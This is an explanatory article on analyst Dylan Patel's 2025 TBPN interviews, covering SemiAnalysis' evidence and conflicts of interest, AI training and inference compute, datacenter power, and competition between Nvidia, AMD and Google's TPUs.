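# Dylan Patel on TBPN: GPUs, datacenters and AI compute in 2025

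## Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis and the TBPN interviews

Dylan Patel is an analyst of the chips and datacenters used for artificial intelligence. He founded the research firm SemiAnalysis and is its chief executive and chief analyst. In 2025 he gave three interviews to TBPN, a live online talk show about technology and business. He talked about how AI companies train their models, how much computing power they have, whether anyone can compete with the chipmaker Nvidia, and how far China can keep up. Some of his claims are about things few outsiders can observe, such as the size of OpenAI's largest training run, so it matters where he gets his information and who pays his firm.

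### SemiAnalysis and its evidence

SemiAnalysis has grown from Patel's solo venture into a team since 2020, according to the firm's biography of him, *Dylan Patel*. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he said he had 90 people by 2026, many of them engineers and many from hedge funds.

SemiAnalysis publishes a newsletter and sells more detailed research to clients. Patel explained the difference in a TBPN interview on 1 December 2025, published with a transcript. Clients work in the industry or in finance, and they get the numbers and the latest changes with little explanation. The newsletter comes later and presents the information as a story. He said that clients had already received most of the content of the article he had come to discuss, on Google's AI chips, over the preceding months.

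One of SemiAnalysis' paid products estimates what AI hardware costs to make, buy and run. A company negotiating a large order of chips can compare the seller's estimated cost with the asking price to estimate the seller's margin, and so judge how big a discount it can reasonably demand. The firm's website, SemiAnalysis' *Archive*, also advertises a map of chip factories and an index of prices for GPUs, the mostly Nvidia-made chips that train and run most AI models.

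The firm builds its cost estimates by adding up the prices of chips, memory, racks, cooling and cables, which it collects from across the supply chain. Patel said on 1 December that he was fairly confident of the totals for Google's chips but not of the chips' performance, for which the article gave only a wide range.

SemiAnalysis tracks datacenters partly through satellite images. *Meta Prometheus*, an estimate by Epoch AI, a separate research institute, shows how this can be done. Nearly all the electricity a chip draws becomes heat, so the cooling equipment visible from above roughly indicates how much power the chips inside can use. Dividing that power by the power each chip needs gives a rough count of chips. Epoch AI combines the images with regulatory filings and data on which chips are available. SemiAnalysis keeps its own estimates in a proprietary datacenter model, and in *xAI's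 Colossus 2* it published some of the data that clients could already see.

SemiAnalysis also gets information from insiders. It learned the name of Meta's Ohio project, Prometheus, from sources inside Meta's infrastructure organisation, according to its article *Meta Superintelligence*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited a SemiAnalysis forecast of Meta's computing power when he announced the project in July 2025, DIGITIMES reported.

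SemiAnalysis also tests companies that rent out GPUs and rates them in ClusterMAX. Patel told TBPN on 6 June that its staff had tried 40 of these providers, usually on hundreds of GPUs and in some cases on thousands. In October the firm added InferenceMAX, a daily test of how fast and how cheaply different chips run trained models.

Evidence about buildings and prices deserves more trust than evidence about what goes on inside AI laboratories, which outsiders can't easily check. On 6 June Patel said that OpenAI will not tell even Nvidia how its models are built, yet in the same hour he described the internal design of OpenAI's GPT-4 without saying where the details came from. He may well be right about them, but listeners have only his word for it.

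### Who pays, and other interests

SemiAnalysis sells research to the industry it covers, and the largest companies pay it the most, as Patel acknowledged to TBPN in December. He was emphatic that it does not sell ClusterMAX ratings. It does earn money from related work, when clients hire it to examine a GPU rental company before they buy the company, invest in it or sign a very large contract with it. According to Patel, different people do the ratings and the paid research.

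Patel gave an example of the two groups disagreeing. The raters thought poorly of Iris Energy as a place to rent GPUs, but the research side recommended its shares because its datacenters and power were valuable regardless of how well it ran GPUs. This is some evidence that the groups work separately, though it comes from Patel himself.

InferenceMAX has a similar complication, because companies with a stake in the results also make the test affordable. Its backers include Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and cloud companies gave it GPU time worth tens of millions of dollars, according to TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel launches InferenceMax* (2025), a third-party summary of the October interview. Patel put his own firm's engineering costs for the project at more than $1 million a year.

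Patel has also invested personally in Prime Intellect, a startup that trains models on computers in many locations. He confirmed the investment on 6 June, when TBPN co-host Jordi Hays asked him about the company. He called himself "pretty impartial" and added that ClusterMAX had not given the company the best review. He then praised the startup's research at some length.

He also shares a house in San Francisco with Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who calls him a roommate in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dylan Patel*. By 1 December people online were asking whether he could be independent of Anthropic. The hosts joked about who washes the dishes, and Patel replied in the same tone that they were friends who lived together by choice and paid a cleaner. Nobody asked whether he publishes things he hears from Douglas, or whether the friendship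 affects his view of Anthropic, which he had ranked second among AI companies, behind OpenAI, around June.

It is hard to say how Patel's business interests affect his judgment. SemiAnalysis has a strong reason to get prices right, because a client who negotiates with a wrong cost estimate loses money and will not renew. But the firm depends on selling research about AI spending, so it does better when people expect that spending to continue. His claims about hardware costs probably deserve more confidence than his enthusiasm about how large the AI buildout will get.

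### TBPN and its sale to OpenAI

Entrepreneurs John Coogan and Jordi Hays launched the Technology Business Programming Network (TBPN) in October 2024, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media*. They broadcast live from Los Angeles for three hours every weekday. Their guests include company founders and venture capitalists, and the hosts bang a gong when one of them announces new funding, according to CTV News' *OpenAI buys tech talk show TBPN in push to shape AI narrative*. They also banged it for Patel on 6 June, although he had not yet announced anything.

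Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) calls TBPN's audience "small but influential". Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in the US Congress, appeared after Patel on the 1 December show and told the hosts that everyone in his district was tuning in.

The interviews are friendly and fast, with sponsors' messages read out between segments. Coogan and Hays know the subject well enough to ask good questions, but they usually don't challenge Patel's claims. One exception came in December, when Coogan asked where a set of cost figures came from and how sure Patel was of them. Patel jokes often, and some of his numbers are obviously part of a joke.

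OpenAI announced on 2 April 2026 that it had bought the show. In *OpenAI acquires TBPN*, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo (2026) told staff that it was one of the places where the conversation about AI happens. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires tech industry podcast company TBPN* (2026) cites a Financial Times source who put the price in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". CMOtech's *OpenAI acquires TBPN to expand media and strategy reach* (2026) reported that TBPN joined OpenAI's strategy organisation, under Chris Lehane, and kept the right to choose its guests and make its own editorial decisions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he did not expect the hosts to go any easier on the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026).

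All of Patel's 2025 interviews came before the sale, so OpenAI did not own the show when he discussed OpenAI on it. But Altman had funded Coogan's first company in 2013, as Coogan wrote in *OpenAI acquires popular tech news show TBPN* on the day of the announcement.

### The interviews

Patel appeared three times in 2025 and came back in February 2026 for an interview that serves as a follow-up.

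| Date | Length | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2025 | About 60 minutes | OpenAI's training runs, DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies, robots, electricity, Meta, Apple, AMD |
| 10 October 2025 | Not listed | Launch of InferenceMAX, Nvidia against AMD, how quickly GPUs lose their value, Oracle's profits |
| 1 December 2025 | About 32 minutes | Google's plan to sell its own AI chips (TPUs) to other companies, Nvidia's response, ClusterMAX |
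| 3 February 2026 | Not listed | Datacenters in space, new kinds of chip, training across several datacenters, the supply of chips from Taiwan |

The June interview is the broadest. In the February interview, which TBPN recorded at the Cisco AI Summit in San Francisco, Patel returned to several subjects from June.

Other people from SemiAnalysis also appeared on TBPN, and their views are easily mistaken for Patel's. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis*, an index of the firm's interviews, has 13 entries from June 2025 to February 2026, and only four are his. Doug O'Laughlin, the firm's president, spoke about OpenAI's deals with chipmakers on 6 October and appeared again on 17 December. Jordan Nanos spoke on 12 November about how long datacenter equipment lasts. An entry for 10 November, on a new edition of ClusterMAX, lists the firm but no speaker.

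The speaker on 17 July was Jeremie Ontiveros, who discussed Meta's datacenters (TBPN Digest, *SemiAnalysis on Meta's Project Prometheus*, 2025). That summary is harsh about Meta's Llama 4 models, with the word "failure" in its headline. Patel had been milder on 6 June, saying that one of the two released models was really bad and the other pretty good, and that he was more optimistic about Meta in the long run than most people.

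TBPN's transcripts are the best record of what Patel said, but they are software-generated and contain errors. They identify speakers by number instead of name, and Patel is Speaker 3 in June, Speaker 6 in December and Speaker 1 in February. The chip startup Cerebras appears as "Cerberus". The December transcript has Coogan putting Nvidia's market value at more than $44 trillion, but the rest of the sentence makes it clear that the figure was about $4.4 trillion. The October summary is in TBPN Digest's words, not Patel's.

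### How a model is trained and served

Most of what Patel talks about comes down to three jobs that AI companies do with their chips: pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference.

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict text. The text is divided into tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. During pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its error at that point is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The error is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. The training software then changes all the weights slightly to reduce the average error, and repeats this many times.

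On 6 June Patel told TBPN how this works in a datacenter. The chips process a set number of tokens, exchange their results, update the weights and repeat the cycle roughly every 15 to 60 seconds. Engineers set the model's size at this stage, and Patel said later training does not change it.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as maths problems or pieces of code, and software checks whether each attempt succeeded. Training then makes successful kinds of output more likely. As Patel explained to TBPN in February, the chips spend most of their time producing attempts. Only the output that passes the check is used to update the weights. The chips exchange much less data than in pretraining, at intervals of minutes rather than seconds.

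Inference means running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer users. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and every token requires another pass through the model. Engineers know in advance how much work a training run will involve, but the inference workload depends on when people use the model. Patel said in June that people use ChatGPT much less at night and at weekends, and that an AI company can switch some of the idle chips to generating attempts for reinforcement learning, then switch them back in about a minute when demand returns. Training and inference used to run on separate clusters, but that division was blurring.

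All three jobs consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A GPU is good at this because it does many multiplications at once. Google designs its own chip for this, the TPU. A single chip would take far too long to train a leading model, so companies network thousands of them into a cluster that works on one job. The network matters nearly as much as the chips, because a chip sits idle while it waits for results from another.

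People in the industry usually describe a cluster's size by its power. Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Prometheus was using about 471 megawatts for its computing equipment in October 2026 and had the computing capacity of about 536,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used for comparison. It put the capital cost at $17.8 billion. A gigawatt, the figure Patel and his hosts mention most often, is about twice Prometheus's 471 megawatts.

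Few organisations can pay for this. The largest datacenter owners, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, are called hyperscalers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to other companies, as do smaller specialists such as CoreWeave, which Patel calls neoclouds. The hyperscalers also develop their own AI, so an AI company that needs a bigger cluster may have to rent it from a competitor. When Coogan asked on 6 June why OpenAI could not use another company's cluster, Patel mostly talked about that rivalry.

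## Training runs and the datacenters they need

### The GPT-4.5 ceiling

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, developed as Orion, in February 2025. Patel told TBPN on 6 June that OpenAI had no cluster big enough for a larger pretraining run than GPT-4.5's and could not attempt one until about the end of the year. OpenAI was waiting for Stargate, its datacenter programme with Oracle and SoftBank, to open its first site in Abilene, Texas.

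The amount of computing in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of that speed the software achieves, times the length of the run. A lab with a fixed cluster can do more computing by training for longer, but large runs already take months. Doubling the length ties up the lab's best cluster and produces a model whose design is out of date, so in practice a much larger run needs more chips.

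Those chips also have to be close together because they exchange results often. A model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Sending a full copy between two sites every 30 seconds would require a steady 67 gigabytes a second. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that chips in the same rack exchange data at terabytes a second, but chips across the country from each other only at gigabytes a second. He told TBPN in February that Google has partly overcome the problem by building groups of datacenters about 40 miles apart and pretraining across them.

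In the meantime, OpenAI had other ways to improve its models. It kept changing their design so that they cost less to train and run. Patel's example was GPT-4.1, which was more efficient than GPT-4o. He expected the next model to be somewhat larger but still smaller than GPT-4.5. He said most of the attention was on reinforcement learning, which lets a lab put more computing into a model without making it bigger. OpenAI was using it for o3, a model that reasons step by step before it answers.

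By March 2026 Patel had another explanation for why labs kept their models small, which would apply even to a lab with plenty of chips. He compared models of one trillion and five trillion weights. In reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task takes five times as much compute on the larger model. If the larger model needs only half as many attempts to learn the same amount, its training still takes 2.5 times as long. The smaller model is ready sooner, and the lab can use it to help build the next one. So the lack of a bigger cluster was probably not the only reason OpenAI didn't go beyond GPT-4.5.

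OpenAI published some of the evidence in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the pretraining loss, or average prediction error, of the company's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code that they did not see in training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and later models have gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

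Pretraining loss has fallen faster since February 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This fits Patel's account fairly well. The analysis dates models by release, so OpenAI would have pretrained the models that begin the steep part of the line some months earlier, around when he expected Stargate to open. But better training methods could produce the same curve on the same chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computing more efficiently, not from having more of it. We can't tell from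 the loss figures how much each contributed.

GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, and some concluded that pretraining had plateaued. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's figures as confirmation that it had not, and they are hard to read any other way.

### Renting from rivals

Patel was wrong about who would rent computing power to OpenAI. On 6 June he said that Amazon would "absolutely not" do so and that there was "no way" Google would. Four days later Reuters reported that OpenAI had agreed in May to rent from Google. Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract with OpenAI in November. By March 2026 Patel was saying that OpenAI had "tons of capacity" from Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

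The rivalry Patel described was real. He said Microsoft had been building a huge datacenter in Wisconsin for OpenAI's next big cluster, but the project went to Texas without Microsoft after the two companies fell out. He also mentioned that Windsurf, a coding startup OpenAI was then trying to buy, had lost access to a competitor's models before the deal closed. He seems to have underestimated how much a cloud company wants a very large tenant, even one that competes with it.

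Money turned out to be a bigger obstacle. Patel said in March 2026 that suppliers would not sign with OpenAI for about four months because they doubted it could pay. They changed their minds after it raised $110 billion.

His mistake about Amazon and Google doesn't much weaken the claim about GPT-4.5. OpenAI can serve its users from capacity spread across several clouds, but that does not give it one larger cluster for a pretraining run.

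### Gigawatt sites

In June 2025 Patel forecast that by 2026 or 2027 all the leading companies would have gigawatt-scale datacenters with close to a million chips each. He named Stargate and Meta's project in Louisiana as examples.

Construction has been somewhat slower than the early end of that range, but not so slow as to rule out 2027. The developer Crusoe was still building the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site in March 2026. Dwarkesh Patel put the peak workforce there at about 5,000. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio was still a little under half a gigawatt in October 2026. Meta's larger Louisiana site, Hyperion, has a longer schedule. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that it would be able to grow to five gigawatts over several years.

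Patel's figure of a million chips per gigawatt was too high as a count of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips but about right as a measure of computing capacity in older H100s. A rack of Blackwell chips, the generation that companies were installing in early 2026, holds 72 GPUs and draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, so a gigawatt of computing equipment includes about 510,000 to 600,000 GPUs. But Blackwell chips are much faster than H100s. If Prometheus grew to a full gigawatt with the same mix of chips, it would have the computing capacity of about 1.1 million H100s.

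A gigawatt of datacenter capacity cost about $40 billion to build in 2024 and now costs more than $60 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn's report on a panel discussion with Patel on 23 October 2026. The report did not attribute those figures to a particular speaker. Epoch AI's estimate for Prometheus works out at about $38 billion per gigawatt, closer to the 2024 figure, so the total evidently varies with what an estimate includes and when the owner bought the chips.

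Rents have risen faster in some deals. In March 2026 a gigawatt of computing usually rented for $10 billion to $13 billion a year. Patel told Sequoia Capital that by the middle of the year Google was renting GPUs from SpaceX at about $25 billion per gigawatt a year. Ignoring running costs, an owner who spent $60 billion on a gigawatt would need four and a half to six years to earn the money back at the March prices, but less than two and a half at the SpaceX price.

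### Gas, solar contracts and nuclear power

When Hays asked about nuclear power in June 2025, Patel said "everyone just uses gas" and listed Stargate in Texas, Meta in Louisiana, xAI in Memphis and Amazon in Indiana as examples.

A gas plant can power a datacenter day and night. A company can also build the plant on its own land, which avoids the wait for permits and a grid connection. In March 2026, Patel expected about half the datacenter capacity added late in the decade to get its power this way. On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but electricity is a small part of the total cost. An H100 costs its owner about $1.40 an hour over five years, and Patel estimated that doubling the price of power would raise this to about $1.50.

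For the same reason, Patel was not very worried about a shortage of turbines. Only three manufacturers make the large, efficient kind, but SemiAnalysis was tracking 16 suppliers of gas-fired generating equipment. Companies can also use ship engines or adapt truck diesel engines. He told TBPN in February 2026 that power had been the industry's biggest constraint in 2024 and 2025, but that he expected the shortage of chips to become the biggest constraint again by 2027.

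Some of the companies that burn this gas have promised to use clean energy, and Patel explained how they reconcile the two. A company signs a power purchase agreement with, for instance, a solar farm 100 miles away, buying the farm's output and selling it to the grid. The datacenter takes its electricity from the grid, where much of it comes from gas plants. If the solar farm generates as much over a day as the datacenter consumes, the company can count the datacenter as green, including at night.

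A datacenter that draws a steady gigawatt uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day. A solar farm typically averages about a quarter of its peak output, so matching that daily total would take roughly four gigawatts of panels. At noon the farm would send the grid far more power than the datacenter uses, and at midnight it would send none.

Patel called this pretending to be green. That is a bit harsh, because a new solar farm paid for by such an agreement replaces some gas generation elsewhere during the day. But he is right that the solar farm does not supply the datacenter after dark, and somebody still has to build and run the gas plant.

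Patel thought new nuclear reactors would take too long to build to matter much to a company that expects AI to transform the economy by 2027, or even 2032. Small modular reactors are supposed to be quicker, but he said that US rules still required an enormous concrete containment zone around them, and that the government's recent orders supporting nuclear power had not changed this. Meta had just agreed to buy power from the nuclear operator Constellation for 20 years. He thought such deals mostly move existing nuclear power from other customers to datacenters, and the other customers then turn to gas.

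The argument about reactors depends on its timetable. Patel himself told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that AI would be using terawatts of power by 2040, and reactors that companies start building now could be running well before then.

### Datacenters in space

Solar panels in the right orbit get almost constant sunlight, so a datacenter there would have practically free power. When Coogan brought the idea up in June 2025, Patel objected that nobody could repair the chips and that there was no way to get rid of the heat.

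GPUs fail often. The usual fix is to restart the server, or to unplug the GPU or an optical cable connector and plug it back in, which requires people on site. In February 2026 Patel told TBPN that 10 to 15% of Blackwell chips fail within two weeks of being switched on, compared with 5% for the previous generation, Hopper. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX wants to build datacenters in orbit, argues that chips fail much less after this early period. Patel replies that a company would then have to test the chips on the ground, take the cluster apart, launch it and set it up again. If that took six months, it would use up a tenth of a chip's five-year life while chips are scarce.

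He also said that Microsoft's underwater datacenter project had failed for the same reason. This is a poor example because, although Microsoft did drop the project, it had reported that the sealed servers broke down at one-eighth the rate of those on land. They were ordinary servers, not dense racks of GPUs, so the result is weak evidence for or against datacenters in space.

On cooling, Patel had the physics wrong. He said that heat leaves a machine when air or water carries it away, and that with almost no particles in space there is "no way to radiate heat away". Radiation needs no particles. Any warm surface gives off heat as infrared light, including in a vacuum, and the power it radiates is

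P = εσAT⁴

where A is the surface area, T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power) and ε, the emissivity, measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator. At 300 K, about 27°C, and an emissivity of 0.9, each side of a flat panel gives off about 413 watts per square metre. A rack that draws 120 kilowatts would therefore need about 145 square metres of panel radiating from both sides, if one ignores the sunlight that the panel absorbs. A gigawatt would need about 1.2 square kilometres. Because of the fourth power, a hotter radiator can be much smaller: at 350 K the rack would need only about 78 square metres.

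By February 2026 Patel had changed his mind, telling TBPN that a massive radiator would solve the problem by the end of the decade and that launch costs would be fine too. He still thought repairs were the main difficulty, and he added an economic objection that is probably stronger than either of his original ones. Power makes up less than 10% of the cost of a cluster, so free sunlight saves very little. Satellites also can't be very large, and leading models increasingly run across hundreds of chips, so the satellites would need fast laser links between them. Those links cost more than the mass-produced optical parts in a datacenter.

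The heads of computing at xAI and Anthropic have a bet on whether 1% of the world's datacenter capacity will be in space by 2028. Patel would bet against it, but he did not think it absurd, because he estimated that it would take about 150 launches of SpaceX's Starship rocket. In mid-2026 he told Sequoia Capital, a large investor in SpaceX, that space would have less than 1% of computing capacity in 2030 but probably more than half of the new capacity added in 2040. The 2030 forecast follows from his argument about scarce chips. The 2040 forecast is much less certain because it assumes that chips will be plentiful by then and that land and power on Earth will be hard to get.

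### Who will control the computing power

In June 2025 Patel told TBPN that he worried about AI becoming more centralised, with fewer companies having more control over people's data and the automation of the whole economy. "Centralization begets tyranny," he said, but added that he wasn't being dogmatic about it.

The only alternative he could see was decentralised training, in which people in many places contribute chips to the same model, so he was excited about Prime Intellect, a startup in which he has a stake. It had used this method both to train models and to do reinforcement learning, and had published its work for anyone to use.

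The industry's shift to reinforcement learning makes this easier, because the chips have much less data to exchange. A million tokens, at four bytes each, take up four megabytes, whereas a full copy of the trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes. The chips still need an updated copy of the weights occasionally.

The largest companies can use the same methods to combine their own datacenters, which works against Patel's hope. He said in February 2026 that they were already training across several sites. Decentralised training lets small owners pool their chips, but they still have to obtain enough chips to compete.

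By August 2026, Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's computing power by 2028, though they would rent much of it from companies that own the buildings and chips. On the Dwarkesh Podcast that month, he said that about a third of the capacity coming online in 2026 was for the two labs, and that their share was growing. A megawatt of computing costs roughly $10 million to $15 million a year, and Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from one. A lab that earns that much can outbid almost anyone else for more. The forecast depends on the labs continuing to earn far more from computing than their competitors do.

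Lenders are adding to the concentration. Dylan Patel said at the October panel that smaller cloud companies could hardly borrow to build a cluster unless a hyperscaler or a major AI lab had already promised to rent it. Even with a promise from Anthropic or OpenAI, they might have to pay 13 to 15% interest. Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he and Dylan Patel couldn't work out in their August conversation whether anything could counter the concentration.

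## Serving users, and the competition to Nvidia's chips

### Speed against cost

Once a company has its chips, it must decide how many users to serve on each one. Patel told TBPN on 6 June 2025 that a chip serving one user replies extremely fast. If it serves hundreds at once, each gets a slower reply, but the chip produces far more tokens in total. Serving many users together is called batching.

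Batching helps because a chip must read the model's weights from memory for every token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. With a batch of users, the chip reads the weights once for everyone's next token. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX™*, compare a city bus with a Ferrari, which may cost about the same to own, but the bus spreads the cost over dozens of passengers.

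The chip costs the same per hour either way, so

cost per million tokens = 1,000,000 × C / (3,600 × N × s)

where C is the hourly cost of the chip, N is the number of users and s is the number of tokens each user gets per second. As an illustration, take a chip that costs $2 an hour. With one user at 200 tokens a second, it produces 720,000 tokens an hour, at about $2.78 per million. With 100 users at 20 tokens a second each, it produces 7.2 million, at about $0.28 per million. DeepSeek, which is short of chips, accepts slow replies for this reason.

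Some customers would rather pay for speed. Patel told TBPN in February 2026 that this was increasingly true of people who use AI agents, which can work on a task for half an hour or more. He said many of them would happily pay ten times the price for work finished ten times faster. OpenAI had agreed to use 750 megawatts of very fast chips from the startup Cerebras. That is less than 5% of the 16 gigawatts Patel expected OpenAI to have by the end of 2028, so most of its users would still get slower service.

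### Surges and quiet nights

In early 2025, people rushed to ChatGPT to make pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and many of their requests failed. In June, Coogan asked what breaks when companies say their GPUs are "on fire", since chips work just as hard during training.

Patel replied that a training workload is predictable, but when user demand surges, the company puts more people on each chip and everyone's replies slow down. Each conversation takes up memory alongside the model's weights, so the chips eventually run out and the company has to turn new requests away.

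A breakdown at such a moment is worse than usual because no spare GPUs can take over. Suppose a company has eight servers, each running at 90% of its capacity. If one breaks down, the other seven would have to run at about 103% to handle the same load, so some requests would fail.

A company with enough chips for its busiest hours can switch the idle ones to reinforcement learning at night. That makes it hard for Nvidia to know what share of its hardware is used for training. Coogan said Nvidia had once put inference at 40% but had not updated the figure. Patel said Nvidia could only guess, partly because its customers are secretive. It also isn't obvious whether the night's work counts as training or inference, because the GPU produces training data by running a model to generate tokens, just as it does to answer users by day.

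### AMD's discount

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, was aiming mostly at inference. Patel said in June that AMD's MI300 chip cost about 80% as much as Nvidia's equivalent and performed about the same, with some variation between tasks. AMD was about to launch the MI355X, which would cost two thirds as much as Nvidia's Blackwell, but Patel didn't yet know how well it would perform. Counting only the purchase price, it would be the better buy only if it delivered more than two thirds of Blackwell's performance.

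In practice it has to do a little better than that, because a cheaper chip still needs a building and electricity. Chen and colleagues put datacenter rent and electricity at less than 20% of the total cost of owning a GPU. If they make up 20%, and AMD's discount applies to the rest, the AMD chip's total cost is 73% of Nvidia's, so it needs at least 73% of the performance. The MI355X also draws 1.4 kilowatts, compared with 1 kilowatt for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, which raises the required performance further.

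Nvidia was raising it too, by giving away software called Dynamo that manages inference across many GPUs. Dynamo can have some chips process users' prompts while others generate the answers, so that the two jobs don't interfere with each other. AMD's chips can't use Dynamo. The hyperscalers and leading AI labs can write their own equivalent, but Patel thought it made no sense for anyone else to copy something Nvidia provides free. He said Meta was excited about AMD's new chip, but not many other customers were.

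AMD had just taken on the staff of two startups, Brium and Untether AI. Patel approved, but he thought AMD often paid its own recruits too little and spent too much buying back its shares.

### What InferenceMAX has found

Chipmakers tend to publish the measurements that make their hardware look good. InferenceMAX, which SemiAnalysis launched in October 2025, was meant to make that harder. Every night it tests hundreds of chips with current versions of the software that companies use to serve models.

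The first version ran three models that anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A program sends them random text in amounts typical of chat, reasoning or summarising. For reasoning, about 1,000 tokens go in and 8,000 come out. The program keeps 4 requests running at once, then 8, 16 and so on, and records the speed per user and the total output per GPU at each level. SemiAnalysis combines these results with its own estimates of cost and power to calculate the cost per million tokens and the output per megawatt.

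AMD, Nvidia and several cloud companies, including CoreWeave and Crusoe, supply chips for the test. The two chipmakers also suggest the settings, which caused a dispute before the launch. AMD noticed that Nvidia's software was warming up before the measured part of the DeepSeek test, which AMD hadn't known was allowed. SemiAnalysis admitted that its rules had been unclear, banned warm-ups for the time being and made the test up to five times longer.

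The first results were mixed. On gpt-oss-120B, when summarising, AMD's MI355X produced cheaper tokens than Nvidia's B200 at speeds up to about 225 tokens a second per user, which includes the 150 to 200 at which most real services run that model. On DeepSeek, however, the B200 gave users 1.5 times the speed for the same cost. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that work together, did better still, with a quarter of the cost per token at about 35 tokens a second. Chen and colleagues consider DeepSeek the best stand-in for OpenAI's large models, so the DeepSeek results were probably more important for the leading labs.

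Blackwell also produced about 20% more tokens per megawatt than AMD's chip on gpt-oss-120B. A difference of that size changes the total cost by less than 4%, because rent and electricity are a small part of it. But a company that can't get more power would produce about a sixth fewer tokens with AMD's chip. According to TBPN Digest, Patel concluded that the choice between AMD and Nvidia depends on whether the buyer is short of money or power.

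SemiAnalysis has since renamed the test InferenceX. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) extended it to newer chips and to methods the leading labs use, such as spreading a model's parts over many GPUs. A full run takes close to 1,000 GPUs. Nvidia was clearly ahead with these methods, especially when it used whole racks, according to a summary on the chip industry forum SemiWiki. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* put AMD's MI355X 47% below Nvidia's B200 on Qwen3.5, a large Chinese model. If that figure reflects output per chip, AMD's chip would have to cost little more than half as much as Nvidia's to compete.

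Companies still made selective comparisons after the new test came out. In March 2026 Nvidia used InferenceX data to show its GB300 rack producing 50 times as many tokens per watt as its older Hopper chips. AMD replied in *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) that its MI355X often matched or beat the GB300 when both ran in the same mode. AMD has an obvious interest in saying so, but it was right that the mode matters. Nvidia's rack used less precise numbers than the Hopper chips and predicted several tokens at a time, so the new hardware accounted for only part of the gain.

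Software also improves so quickly that a ranking can be out of date within weeks. In June 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that performance on DeepSeek V4 had improved 100-fold in 26 days. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe software called TileRT that reached 500 tokens a second per user on a single B200 server, about three times as fast as a GB300 rack running the usual software.

### Google starts selling TPUs

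For years Google used its TPUs mostly for its own work, but also rented some out through its cloud. In 2025 it began selling them to other companies to install in their own datacenters. Patel told TBPN on 1 December that Google had perhaps ten possible customers for them, because only a very sophisticated company could use them.

Anthropic had already ordered a million TPUs. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) report in *TPUv7* that Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, would sell 400,000 of them directly to Anthropic in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 a chip. Anthropic would rent the other 600,000 from Google's cloud for an estimated $42 billion. Meta was also interested, and Patel didn't think it was only trying to get a better price from Nvidia, since it was short of power and TPUs were more efficient.

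A cloud company that wanted TPUs might have to knock down walls to install them, because Google designed the racks for its own buildings. They are about three times the usual width and may not fit through another datacenter's doors. The liquid cooling comes from suppliers that have sold only to Google. Patel said these suppliers were used to dealing with a Google engineer who had a team of 20, while a small cloud company might have one person who buys both the cooling and the network equipment.

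Software was a bigger problem. Google was publishing some of its TPU software and letting customers use some of the rest without seeing the code, but it would never release certain parts. Patel pointed out that the Gemini team writes much of this software for its own models, whereas Google's cloud division wants to sell chips, so their interests differ. Nvidia also gets a lot of help from outsiders. Patel estimated that about 40% of the open-source software for its chips came from Chinese companies such as ByteDance and DeepSeek. Anthropic, the largest outside user of TPUs, was not going to publish its TPU software.

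The case for TPUs depends on how much of their speed a customer can use. Patel and colleagues estimated that an outside customer could pay up to 30% less for the latest TPU, Ironwood, than for Nvidia's GB200, and that its peak speed was about 10% lower. GPUs typically reach about 30% of their peak speed in training. On those figures, a TPU would need to reach only about 23% of its peak to give the same value. Anthropic, which has hired many former Google engineers, can probably do much better. But Patel said TPUs were still worse value than GPUs "without a doubt" for anyone using vLLM, a popular free program for serving models.

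Patel was less optimistic about the next TPU. Around 15 of Google's chip staff had left for OpenAI in a single week about a year earlier. Google was also developing one version with Broadcom and another with MediaTek, a cheaper but less experienced partner, because it no longer wanted to pay Broadcom's markup. He thought Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, would be much better as long as it wasn't late.

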